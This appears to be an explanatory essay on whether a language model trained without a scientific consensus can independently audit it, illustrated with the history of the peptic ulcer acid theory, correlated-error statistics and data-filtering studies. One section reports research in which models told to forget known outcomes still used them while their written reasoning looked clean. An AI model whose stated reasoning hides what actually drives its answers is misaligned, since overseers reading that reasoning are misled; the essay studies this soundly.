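# How a filter designer's assumptions can reach an AI auditor that never saw the consensus

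## What it means to keep a conclusion from an AI auditor

An AI auditor is an AI system that people ask to judge whether a conclusion they already accept, such as a medical theory or a moral view, is correct. The consensus under audit consists of that conclusion and the assumptions its holders share. The natural candidate for an auditor is a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, but language models learn from text that people wrote. If nearly all of that text states the consensus, the model may agree only because it is repeating the text, and people would then learn nothing from its agreement.

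One remedy is to remove the consensus from the training text and then ask the resulting model the question. But people have to decide what to remove, how to phrase the question and which answers count as good. Those people usually hold the consensus themselves, or learned their subject from others who did, so their choices may pass the consensus's blind spots on to a model that never read it.

### Training, filtering and asking

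A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it predicts what comes next throughout an enormous body of text while the training software adjusts its internal numbers to make its predictions a little better. The pretrained model can continue a piece of text but does not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning fixes this with a shorter round of training on example requests paired with suitable responses.

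A filter is a procedure for removing training data that states or reveals the consensus. It can be as crude as a list of forbidden words, or it can use another model to read each document and flag the ones to remove. The filter designer writes the removal rule, words the question and sets the standard for answers, and may be a person, a team, or a model acting for them. The remaining text is whatever the filter lets through.

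After training, the designer asks the auditor an open question, one that doesn't mention the consensus answer, such as "What causes peptic ulcers?" rather than "Does excess acid cause peptic ulcers?" The verdict is the auditor's answer as a grader reads and scores it. The grader is often a second language model, called a judge model, which grades answers either in the final test or during training.

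### Why an instruction to forget is not enough

Training a model from scratch is expensive, and it would be far cheaper to tell an existing model to set aside what it knows. Researchers who test models as forecasters have tried this because it would let them use events that have already happened. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the instruction leaves a 52% gap to true ignorance. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) cites this figure in its study of whether models that read central-bank documents are partly remembering the outcome. The figure does not mean that the models did 52% better than an ignorant model would have.

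Li and colleagues gave nine models about 470 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. About 200 of the questions had resolved before any of the models' training data ended, so every model had probably read the answers. The rest resolved after every model's training data ended. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. They measured the forecasts by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both sets, but it removed only 48% of their advantage on the earlier questions.

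Human forecasters on the same site did not find the later questions harder, with average scores of 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one. On a batch of questions from late 2024, a model whose training data covered the events scored 0.136, compared with 0.204 for a model whose data ended before them.

The leak is worrying for auditing because it was hard to detect. An automated check found more than 98% of the models' written reasoning free of forbidden references, so a designer who read the explanations would have noticed almost nothing. Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning wrote slightly cleaner explanations but leaked more. The leak also varied by subject: the instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that heavily covered events are harder to suppress. If they are right, a consensus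 should be among the hardest things to suppress, since few things recur in text as often. This is an extrapolation from an experiment on forecasts, which did not test methods that erase a topic by altering a model's internals.

Leaving the text out from the start avoids this particular problem, but nobody seems to have done it for an audit. The closest examples are time-cutoff models, which are trained only on text dated before a chosen year. Researchers such as Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, build them to study the past or to keep hindsight out of forecasts. There is also a plan to train a model on text that doesn't discuss consciousness and see what it reports about itself. No published experiment appears to vary the filter designer and record the effect on the verdict.

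### A consensus that turned out to be wrong

The search for the cause of peptic ulcers illustrates the proposal, and we now know the answer. Peptic ulcers are open sores in the lining of the stomach or of the duodenum, the stretch of intestine just below it. For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed acid. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) traces the slogan "no acid, no ulcer" to Karl Schwarz in 1910. From the 1930s, a psychological theory developed alongside the acid theory, holding that stress or an "ulcer personality" made people vulnerable. Doctors treated ulcers by reducing acid, either with drugs or with vagotomy, an operation that cuts the nerve controlling acid secretion. Patients often improved, which made the acid theory look right, although ulcers healed by drugs tended to come back. According to a Nobel Assembly press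 release (2005), stress and lifestyle were still considered the major causes in 1982.

The underlying belief was that bacteria could not live in the stomach. In his Nobel lecture, *Helicobacter* (2005), the Australian pathologist Robin Warren recalls that when he was a student, this seemed so obvious that it hardly needed saying.

In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer seemed to confirm it. He examined the stomach lining of 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy, and found no bacteria. However, he used haematoxylin and eosin, a stain that shows tissue structure very well but, as later work showed, is poor for finding spiral bacteria. In *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, Šešelja and Straßer identify the stain as the key difference between Palmer's study and later work that found the bacteria using a silver stain. Freedberg and Barron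 had warned about Palmer's staining method in an earlier paper, which he cited.

Radomski and colleagues doubt that Palmer caused the thirty or so lost years that many accounts blame on him. They searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before his study, and found the string "acid" in 145 of them. Four named bacteria as a possible cause. The search missed books and work in other languages, but the margin is so wide that English-speaking specialists must have almost abandoned the bacterial idea before Palmer published. This matters to filter designers because deleting one faulty paper would not have removed the obstacle, which was a background belief spread through a whole literature.

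Microscopists had identified bacteria in stomach ulcers by 1875, and a 1975 report found them in 80% of patients with gastric ulcers. Dubois (1995) writes in *Spiral bacteria in the human stomach* that scientists, then busy developing anti-ulcer drugs, largely ignored the report.

Warren found his own first case in June 1979, in a routine biopsy. By then, flexible endoscopes had begun to give pathologists small, well-preserved samples of stomach lining, and Warren happened to be interested in silver stains. His colleagues eventually accepted that the bacteria were there but doubted that they mattered. In 1982 he and Barry Marshall, a young doctor looking for a research project, took biopsies from 100 patients. At first nothing grew, because the technicians threw out the culture plates after 48 hours, as they did with routine samples. Then some plates stayed in the incubator for five days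 over Easter, and a new kind of bacterium appeared. Every patient with a duodenal ulcer carried it.

Marshall and Warren published letters in *The Lancet* in 1983. Their full paper followed in 1984, after the editors had failed to find reviewers who believed the findings and another laboratory had repeated the work. According to the magazine *The Biomedical Scientist*, a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antimicrobial drugs for infected ulcer patients in February 1994. Marshall and Warren received the Nobel Prize in 2005, when the Nobel Assembly attributed more than 90% of duodenal ulcers and up to 80% of gastric ulcers to the bacterium, now named *Helicobacter pylori*. The Assembly also described a role for acid. Inflammation from the infection raises acid production, and the extra acid helps duodenal ulcers to form.

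### What the designer decides

Suppose a team of gastroenterologists in 1980 had today's technology and wanted to check the acid theory. They train an auditor on medical and general text up to that year, with the acid theory removed. Warren has seen his bacteria but published nothing, so the text doesn't state the correct answer outright. The team has four decisions to make, in roughly this order.

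1. Where does the boundary of removal run? Papers arguing that acid causes ulcers obviously go. It is less clear what to do with a surgical manual on vagotomy, or with the stress theory. Palmer's study is about bacteria, and a team that regards the sterile stomach as plain anatomy has no reason to touch it.

2. How should the question read? "What causes peptic ulcers?" leaves room for an infection. But an editorial in *The Lancet* in the late 1940s had reduced the possibilities to two: stomach contents that erode more strongly, or a lining that resists them less. A team brought up on that division might ask which of the two is to blame and think the question perfectly neutral.

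3. What training will teach the model to answer? Someone has to supply the example questions and responses for instruction tuning. Those examples show the model what a good explanation of a disease looks like, including what sort of cause it names and how sure it sounds.

4. How will the team score the answer? Imagine that the auditor replies that the cause is unknown and that somebody should look for bacteria again with a silver stain. That is arguably the best verdict the text of 1980 could support, since a model that only reads cannot stain a biopsy. A grader who knows that the stomach is sterile might mark it wrong. If a judge model applies the same standard during training, the auditor may learn not to give such answers at all.

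These choices fix the auditor's frame, meaning the categories and presuppositions it works with and the range of answers open to it. (A presupposition is something that must be true for a question to have a correct direct answer. The question of whether strong acid or weak resistance is to blame presupposes that it is one of them.)

### Not having read a theory, and being independent of its holders

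The imagined auditor has never read the acid theory, and the team could in principle check this by searching its training data. That search cannot show whether the auditor's errors are independent of the consensus, which is harder to establish. They are independent if, given the truth, the auditor is no more likely to be wrong when the consensus is wrong.

The auditor could fail here because it has read Palmer and many textbooks that say nothing lives in the stomach. When asked what causes ulcers, it could rule out infection for the same reason the gastroenterologists did, and it might well work out the acid theory from the physiology left in the remaining text. The team would then announce that a model with no knowledge of their theory had arrived at it unaided. They would be right that the model wasn't trained on the theory, but they would badly overrate the result, because the premise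 that ruled out the right answer came from them and their colleagues.

Warren is the opposite case. He was fully exposed to the doctrine of the sterile stomach, having learned it as a student, and still found the error. He had better specimens and a stain that most of his colleagues were not using, so his evidence did not share the defect in theirs.

A model that has not seen an answer can still lean towards one because of the text it was trained on. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models dates on which the US Federal Reserve changed its interest-rate target and asked whether each change was a rise or a cut. In one test, each date went to a model whose training text ended before that year began, so it could not know the answer. These models still scored 0.79 on a measure where guessing should earn 0.5. The figure is rough because there were only 31 dates, but the models were clearly drawing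 on something in the earlier text. The researchers could not say what it was. The lean happened to help in that test, but in the ulcer case the earlier text leaned most strongly towards the mistaken view that the stomach is sterile.

Removing the consensus would still be worth something, because it takes away the easiest route to agreement, which is repetition. The text of 1980 did contain clues against the accepted view, including Freedberg and Barron's warning and the 1975 report. A model trained on those reports but not on the consensus might have taken them more seriously than the specialists did. That would depend a good deal on whether the team had left the reports in and whether the question they asked allowed infection as an answer.

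## When the auditor's agreement counts as independent evidence

Suppose the auditor of 1980 answers that excess acid causes ulcers. How much this should increase the gastroenterologists' confidence in their theory depends on how often such an auditor would give the same answer if acid were not the cause. If it would do so almost as often as it would if acid were the cause, its agreement is very weak evidence, however accurate it is on other questions.

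### Independence given the truth

Good judges of a question tend to agree because they respond to the same facts, so we should not want the auditor's answers to be unrelated to the consensus. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) explains this with jurors. If one competent juror thinks the defendant is guilty, the defendant probably is guilty, so the next competent juror will probably think so too. The useful kind of independence is conditional on the truth. Once we know that the defendant is guilty, knowing the first juror's opinion should not help us predict the second's.

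For an audit, the corresponding condition is error independence:

P(auditor wrong | truth, consensus wrong) = P(auditor wrong | truth, consensus right)

Suppose a hundred diseases are all infections, but doctors have recognised only some of them as infections and blamed the rest on something else. If the auditor's errors are independent of the doctors', it will miss the same share of infections in both groups, so if it misses a larger share of the ones the doctors missed, its errors depend on theirs.

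Errors can be correlated even without communication. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine jurors who never speak to each other but are all more lenient when the sun shines. Even if we already know whether the defendant is guilty, one juror's opinion of "innocent" makes it more likely that the sun is shining, and so more likely that the next juror also thinks "innocent". The weather is a common cause of both opinions. They prove that opinions are independent given the truth if no opinion influences another and the truth is the only thing that influences more than one of them. They regard this as a rather special situation.

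Like the sunshine, the designer's assumptions can be a common cause. In the ulcer example, the belief that the stomach is sterile misled the specialists. It would also shape the team's choices and, through them, the auditor's verdict. This could happen even if the team deleted every page that states the acid theory.

### How much agreement is worth

The numbers in this example are invented. Before the audit, the consensus has a 0.8 probability of being right. If the frame contains the true answer, the auditor is right 90% of the time. If the consensus is wrong, the frame leaves out the true answer with probability λ, the exclusion probability. When the true answer is left out, the auditor endorses the consensus 90% of the time, because the consensus is the best answer still available.

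If the consensus is right, then, the auditor agrees with it 90% of the time. If the consensus is wrong, the probability of agreement is

0.1 × (1 − λ) + 0.9 × λ = 0.1 + 0.8λ

The likelihood ratio of agreement is the probability of agreement if the consensus is right divided by the probability of agreement if it is wrong. With λ = 0 this is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. The team started with odds of 4 to 1 that it was right, and multiplying by 9 gives 36 to 1, a probability of 0.973. The ratio for disagreement is the probability of disagreement if the consensus is wrong divided by the probability of disagreement if it is right, which is 9 − 8λ.

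| λ | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Consensus right, after agreement | Likelihood ratio of disagreement | Consensus right, after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.973 | 9 | 0.308 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.952 | 8.2 | 0.328 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.878 | 5 | 0.444 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

As λ rises, agreement loses its value much faster than disagreement. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 makes the auditor five times as likely to endorse a false consensus (50% instead of 10%), but only lowers its chance of rejecting one from 90% to 50%. Even λ = 0.1 cuts the ratio for agreement from 9 to 5. The frame can produce only false agreement, not false disagreement, because designers who hold the consensus will presumably leave their own answer available. A team that suspects its own frame should therefore take a "no" from the auditor more seriously than a "yes". If λ = 1, a "no" is worthless too, because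 the auditor can't reach the truth and dissents only by chance.

The example assumes that whenever the auditor errs about a false consensus, it endorses that consensus. If the question had dozens of possible wrong answers, independent errors would rarely match, and agreement would be stronger evidence than the table suggests. Agreement could also be weaker evidence than the table suggests, because λ covers only answers that the frame excludes altogether. A frame can include the true answer but make it look unlikely, as Palmer's study would have done with infection, and this produces false agreement even when λ = 0.

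### When a second opinion adds weight

Philosophers have argued about when a second person's agreement with the first adds evidence. Alvin Goldman warned novices against simply counting the experts on each side. If a guru's followers believe whatever he says, they will agree with him whether he is right or wrong, so even a thousand of them add no evidence beyond his own opinion. David Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), objected that the principle behind this warning isn't true in general. Jennifer Lackey later argued that it is hard to specify which kind of dependence is supposed to weaken the evidence.

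Whether an auditor has encountered the consensus seems to be a poor guide to whether its agreement is evidence. A student who learned the acid theory from her professor and then spent ten years testing it depends on him heavily, but her agreement is still some evidence because her tests could have shown that he was wrong. The agreement of the auditor with λ = 1 is no evidence at all, even though that auditor has never encountered the theory.

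Zach Barnett, in *Belief dependence* (2019), suggests asking whether we should have expected the experts to agree. If their agreement was certain in advance, their shared belief counts for only as much as one expert's belief would alone. Before running the audit, a filter designer can therefore ask what the model would answer if the consensus were false. But agreement doesn't have to be certain in advance to be worthless as evidence. The auditor with λ = 1 dissents 10% of the time, yet it would be just as likely to agree if the consensus were false.

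Training more auditors barely helps if they all share one frame, even if they are otherwise independent. With λ = 0.5, a second agreeing auditor raises the probability from 0.878 to 0.888. No number of agreeing auditors can raise it above 0.889, because their combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/λ. Two auditors with fully independent errors would have raised it to 0.997.

Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a similar result about voting. They call a problem hard if the evidence or the circumstances make each person more likely to be wrong than right, as when a team of doctors relies on a pregnancy test that has given a false negative. Under their assumptions, as the group grows, the chance that a majority is right approaches the proportion of problems that are easy, rather than certainty. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) applies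 the idea to language models, using a voting model calibrated on votes from 28 of them across four tasks. If the members' errors are correlated for a given correct answer, even a very large committee still makes some errors.

### Programmers who never met

The best-known test of whether separate work produces independent errors comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several people or teams write programs to the same specification without talking to each other. A computer then runs all the programs and takes the majority answer, in the hope that different programs will rarely fail on the same input.

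*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program was part of an imaginary anti-missile system and had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran every program on a million more test cases and compared the output with that of a reference program they trusted.

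Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when independent failures would have produced about 126 (calculated from the test statistic Knight and Leveson report). On two tests, eight programs failed at once. The common faults Knight and Leveson had analysed by then all involved programs from both universities, so being taught at the same university could not explain them.

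Four of the programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Others checked only one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson attributed both mistakes to a poor grasp of numerical analysis and geometry. They did not blame the specification, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities and they had rewritten it.

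This limits what we can learn about filter designers from the experiment. The specification is the closest thing in it to a designer's frame, because one source wrote it and everyone worked from it, but the shared errors apparently came from somewhere else. The experiment is good evidence that keeping people apart does not make their errors independent, but not that whoever writes the specification passes on their own errors.

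The result annoyed some advocates of the technique, particularly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and three of his former students. They complained that the task was small, the testing inadequate and the development process casual. Their own experiment with six programs had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers that identical faults were not the issue. Many of the faults behind the joint failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the programs, but still made the programs fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson found no published evidence that the UCLA group had tested its programs for independent failure. They added that a later NASA-led study of 20 programs, with one of the critics on the team, had reached the same conclusion as theirs.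 The reply is one side's account, although it quotes the critics at length. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for this problem, and that voting might still improve reliability, though by less than the theory predicted.

### Questions that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had offered a simple explanation for joint failures a year earlier. They describe programmers' tendency to make mistakes that cause programs to fail together, which they call the intensity of coincident errors. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, the key idea is that some inputs are more difficult than others.

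Let θ be the share of all the programs people might write that fail on a given input. If we pick two programs at random, the chance that both fail on that input is θ². Averaging over all inputs gives

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so even programs written without any copying will fail together more often than that. Suppose half of all programs fail on each of the hardest 10% of inputs, and none fail on the rest. Each program then fails on 5% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.25% of inputs, but they actually do so on 2.5%, ten times as many.

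Questions put to an auditor also differ in difficulty. Anyone relying on the literature of 1980 would have found it hard to spot an infection, whoever had selected the texts. So if an auditor repeats the doctors' mistake, the designer isn't necessarily to blame. Finding out would require putting the same question to auditors built by different designers.

### Language models share their mistakes

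AI systems reproduce the Knight-Leveson result. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents, using 23 underlying models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs requested, 48 passed the acceptance tests. On a million test cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent.

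The most common shared mistake was to compute the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. This mistake seems to come from the difficulty of the problem rather than a bias in the specification. A smaller group of failures came from the specification's wording, which left it unclear how to compare angles. Voting still reduced the average failure rate, from 387 per million for single programs to 131 per million for groups of three.

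The same pattern shows up when models answer questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they had different designs and came from different companies.

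*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an even higher figure, 87%, for questions about Colombian law. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Most of the errors came from wrong options that many models chose.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) offer some evidence in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that difficulty alone can't explain why models make the same errors. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better, on 400 pairs for which they had reference answers. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Across the six leading models tested, the average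 correlation barely changed after the researchers adjusted for how hard weaker models had found each pair. Two leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as two from the same company. The experiment doesn't identify what causes the shared errors.

These figures depend on the reference answers being right. If an answer key contains a mistake and three good models all give the correct answer, the measurement counts their answers as a shared error. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels made little difference for a group of weaker models, but real mistakes in an answer key are not random, and they matter more when models are nearly always right. An auditor faces an extreme form of this problem, because the people scoring it may be using the consensus as their answer key.

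These correlations also may not apply directly to an auditor, because all these models learned from ordinary, largely unfiltered text, and an auditor trained on deliberately restricted text might make different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that errors correlated at only 0.07 between a leading model and a weaker one released for anyone to run. The correlation may be low partly because of the weaker models' own noise, but it suggests that models don't necessarily share blind spots. The high correlations are a more direct concern for a team that uses one leading model to filter the text and another to grade the answers.

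### The argument against the designer

The case for thinking that designers pass on the consensus's blind spots has four premises:

1. Designers hold the consensus, or people who held it educated them.
2. "Remove the conclusion and ask again" leaves choices open, and the designers have to use their own judgement to make them.
3. Those choices change the verdict.
4. They change it towards the consensus's own errors.

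If all four are true, the auditor's agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. We can't tell how much weaker from these four alone, because that depends on how often the choices produce false agreement.

Premise (1) will usually hold in a specialised field, because only someone who understands the acid theory can recognise a text that reveals it. But that person needn't believe the theory, and a team could hire a historian or a dissenter. Premise (2) would fail if the team could replace its judgement with a mechanical rule, such as discarding everything written after 1900, which requires no opinion about the acid theory. But someone still has to word the question and score the answer. Premise (3) would fail if designers with different views ended up with the same verdict, or if the auditor could recognise a bad question and say so.

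Point (4) doesn't follow from (3), because the team's choices might distort the verdict at random. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a confusing question turns the answer into a coin toss in half of all audits. The likelihood ratio of agreement falls from 9 to 2.3, and so does the ratio of disagreement. The audit has become less informative, but the team has no more reason to distrust a "yes" than a "no".

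The choices might also work against the consensus. A team anxious not to leak its theory could delete the physiology that supports it, so that the auditor misses a correct answer. If this happened in half the audits of true theories, and the auditor then endorsed the theory only 10% of the time, agreement would still have a ratio of 5, while the ratio for disagreement would drop to 1.8. These are the figures for λ = 0.5 in the table, reversed. In this case the team should give more weight to a "yes" than to a "no", and if it mistook the direction of the bias, it would trust the wrong verdict.

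Arguably, the distortion usually favours the consensus. A designer can easily recognise a page that states the theory, but is much less likely to notice an assumption that everyone in the field takes for granted. The filter is therefore likely to remove the conclusion and leave in whatever misled the people who reached it. But the filter also removes the consensus's best supporting arguments, and a conscientious designer may overcorrect, both of which could bias the auditor against the consensus. Which effect is stronger depends on people's habits, so reasoning alone is unlikely to settle it.

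The closest data come from forecasting, and they are weak. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared the subjects on which three older language models and human forecasters tended to overestimate the chance that something would happen. For questions resolved before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the two patterns correlated at 0.87, which Spiro takes as a sign that the models had inherited human biases from their training text. But the comparison rests on only five subject categories, and for later questions the correlation was −0.28. Spiro also reports a correlation of 0.77 between the models' own errors. Part of that may come from the method, which subtracts the same outcome from each model's forecast and so makes the errors correlate even if the forecasts don't. None of these models had a filter designer, so the study can at most suggest that human errors survive in ordinary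 training text. It did not test whether they also survive a filter written by someone who shares them.

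## How the choice of what to remove decides what the auditor learns

Suppose the gastroenterologists of 1980 give their filter one instruction, to withhold the acid theory. Several people could follow it in good faith and still give the auditor very different libraries.

### One instruction, several filters

Imagine 1,000 documents about ulcers. In 700, the writer asserts that acid is the cause. Another 100 dispute this, and 90 of those name the acid theory, because it is hard to argue against a theory without naming it. The other 200 only report data, such as patients' ages or the appearance of a biopsy.

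One designer removes every document that mentions the theory, including the 700 that assert it and 90 of the critical ones. Another removes only the documents that assert the theory, so all the critical ones stay. A more cautious designer removes every mention and also anything that might reveal the theory. If 120 of the 200 data reports describe patients who improved after a drug reduced their acid, she removes those too.

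| What the designer removes | Documents left | Of these, disputing the theory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Whatever asserts the theory | 300 | 100 | 33% |
| Whatever mentions the theory | 210 | 10 | 5% |
| Whatever mentions or suggests the theory | 90 | 10 | 11% |

The shares are only a rough guide to what a language model will conclude, because it doesn't decide by counting the papers on each side. The content of the critics' papers probably matters more. People who doubt a theory collect the facts it explains badly, such as ulcers that return after treatment, and few other people do. Removing every mention of the theory deprives the auditor of most of these facts. Removing only assertions of the theory preserves them, but the critics have to describe the acid theory to attack it, so the auditor still learns it, from opponents whom nobody answers. The cautious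 designer happens to end up close to the original share of dissent, but she has removed the treatment records, which contain the best argument for the acid theory and, in the relapses, a clue against it.

A team that mainly fears leaks will remove every mention of the consensus, including those by critics the team may not want to silence.

Designers of existing filters have faced the same choice, although none of those filters was built for an audit. In *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI, a research group that releases its models openly, describes a filter that keeps dangerous biology out of a model's training data. The filter first searches each document for blocked terms. If a document contains two or more, it goes to a small classifier, a model that decides whether to remove it. This second stage means that a document that merely uses the vocabulary can be kept.

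A word list alone would remove too much of the ulcer library. Blocking the string "acid" would leave only 17 of the 162 papers that Radomski and colleagues searched. It would probably also remove the few that named bacteria, since a paper that weighed possible causes in those years would very likely have discussed acid too.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured how much unrelated text is removed along with the target text. They wanted models that knew biology but not medicine. Their document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but by a finer labelling only half the text in those documents was medical. They therefore also tried removing individual tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology than removing whole documents.

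Applied to ulcers, token removal would keep the critics' papers but delete the words that belong to the theory. An auditor might read that something "cannot explain why the ulcers return" without learning what that something is. This would have the advantage of keeping the awkward fact while removing the theory, but somebody would still have to decide which words belong to the theory. That is hard for a word like "acid", which is also part of the physiology that any account of the stomach needs.

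The cautious designer's rule has a counterpart in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), a study of how a model's description of itself affects its behaviour. The researchers wrote 6,000 short dialogues in which a model says what it is, and filtered them so that none stated or implied a preference, an intention or a claim to consciousness. A second model, Claude Opus 5, checked every question and answer. They conclude that any later effect on behaviour cannot come from the training data itself. That is too strong, because what a sentence implies depends on what the reader already believes. Every page of a vagotomy manual implies the acid theory, for example, but only to a reader who knows what the nerve does. Opus 5 learned from ordinary text, so it draws roughly the usual inferences.

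### Documents that are missing for a reason

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin worked out when an analyst can ignore why data are missing. If the post office loses some of the forms in a postal survey of incomes at random, the average of the rest is still a fair estimate. If young people return fewer forms, but income makes no difference to who replies within each age group, the analyst can correct for age. But if rich people refuse because they are rich, the average comes out too low, and nothing in the returned forms shows by how much. Sending out more forms doesn't help, because the rich will refuse those too.

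A filter for an audit resembles the survey that rich people refuse to answer, because it removes documents based on their position on the cause of ulcers, the very question the auditor has to answer. An auditor with 210 documents cannot tell that 90 critical ones are missing. A bigger library would not help. If the team put 100,000 documents with the same mix through the same filter, 21,000 would remain, and 5% of those would dispute the theory.

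The designer is better off than the survey analyst in one respect, because she still has the documents she removed. If she tried to repair the balance by showing the auditor each of the ten surviving critics ten times, she would multiply whatever is odd about them, because they are not a random sample of the hundred. They are the ones who disagreed without naming what they disagreed with, perhaps because they worked in another field and hardly took part in the argument.

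She would also have to choose a share to aim for. The 10% in the full library doesn't measure how strong the case against acid was, because doctors who believed the acid theory decided which studies to run and which papers to print. If they were wrong, 10% is too low, and nobody in 1980 could have said by how much.

### What nobody thinks of removing

The designer can also remove too little, by leaving in assumptions that she doesn't recognise as part of the consensus. For example, a document can repeat the assumption that the stomach is sterile without mentioning ulcers, and it would then pass through every filter in the table.

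The two errors make each other worse. Removing every mention of the acid theory removes most of the writing by people who might have questioned whether the stomach is sterile, but leaves in the assumption that it is. The auditor then sees no one dispute the assumption, so it seems better supported than it did in the full library.

Documents that "only report data" also reflect somebody's choice of what to measure and how, so they are not neutral either. When Warren and Marshall began, the laboratory discarded culture plates after 48 hours. A report from that laboratory would have recorded no growth, and a filter designer would have kept it as a plain observation. Palmer's study would stay for the same reason. A hospital might measure the acid output of every ulcer patient and never look for an infection. Its records would give the auditor thousands of measurements of acid and none of bacteria.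 A filter that removes claims about the cause would keep these records because they contain none, but they would still lead a reader towards acid as the cause.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s that data alone cannot determine which categories to use. He called an object "grue" if someone has examined it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody has and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if all emeralds are grue, those first examined after the date will be blue rather than green.

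Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't make it a trick word, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen", so to them "green" would be the word that depends on a date. Goodman thought we generalise with "green" because people have done so many times before and it has served them well. He called such words entrenched.

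A language model learns from its training text which words are entrenched. In 1980, medical writers treated "peptic ulcer" as a natural category and acid output as a natural measurement. Doctors now separate ulcers caused by infection from those caused by drugs such as aspirin, but hardly anyone sorted patients that way before 1982. Removing every sentence that says acid causes ulcers would leave the older categories in the text. An auditor trained on that text could easily compare high-acid patients with low-acid patients, but would have little reason to compare infected patients with uninfected ones.

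Goodman's puzzle shows that something besides the data determines the categories, so a designer who has removed every conclusion has not thereby given the auditor raw evidence. The inherited categories can still be good, and usually are, which is why people kept them. A model may also be able to invent better ones.

Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine mostly on the topics in medical exams. It covered symptoms, treatments, physiology and infectious disease, but not psychiatry, psychology, public health or epidemiology. When they asked how adults usually get botulism, a form of poisoning by a bacterial toxin, a model trained without the medical tokens gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. It may have drawn on psychology because the filter had left that subject in the training data. But this was a single answer from a small model, and a model trained with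 a slightly different version of the filter gave a rambling answer about cell division instead.

### A model that has never read about consciousness

The most detailed public discussion of what to remove comes from a plan to train a large language model on text that doesn't discuss consciousness. Such a model would be useful because people write constantly about their inner lives and companies train their chatbots in how to describe themselves, so a chatbot's claim to be conscious proves very little. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that a chatbot's denial is no evidence either if a developer trained it to say that it is not conscious.

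The planners must first decide what to flag. They would like philosophers to sort the candidate material into classes and then to decide class by class, but they can already see cases that a list of classes won't settle. For example, if they exclude pain and pleasure as concepts, they don't know what to do with a biology textbook that describes how organisms react to harmful stimuli. Removing it would take out part of biology, but keeping it would leave in much of what people mean by pain.

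Fiction is harder to filter because its characters remember, wonder, pretend and lie. A reader could learn from them that speakers have private thoughts even if the word "consciousness" never appears. A filter strict enough to remove all of that would remove most fiction and a lot of ordinary conversation. If the designer leaves it in, they can hardly claim to have withheld the subject.

The planners estimate that computing would cost $3 million to $30 million for a model large enough to be interesting. They expect to spend about $30,000 on an initial dataset and about $1 million on data for the full run, which would train a model with around a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). An independent tester would try to get mentions of consciousness past the filter. The planners would publish both the removed and the remaining text so that others could check the boundary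 between them. They have also considered training a second model as a control, using the same pipeline but removing a different concept.

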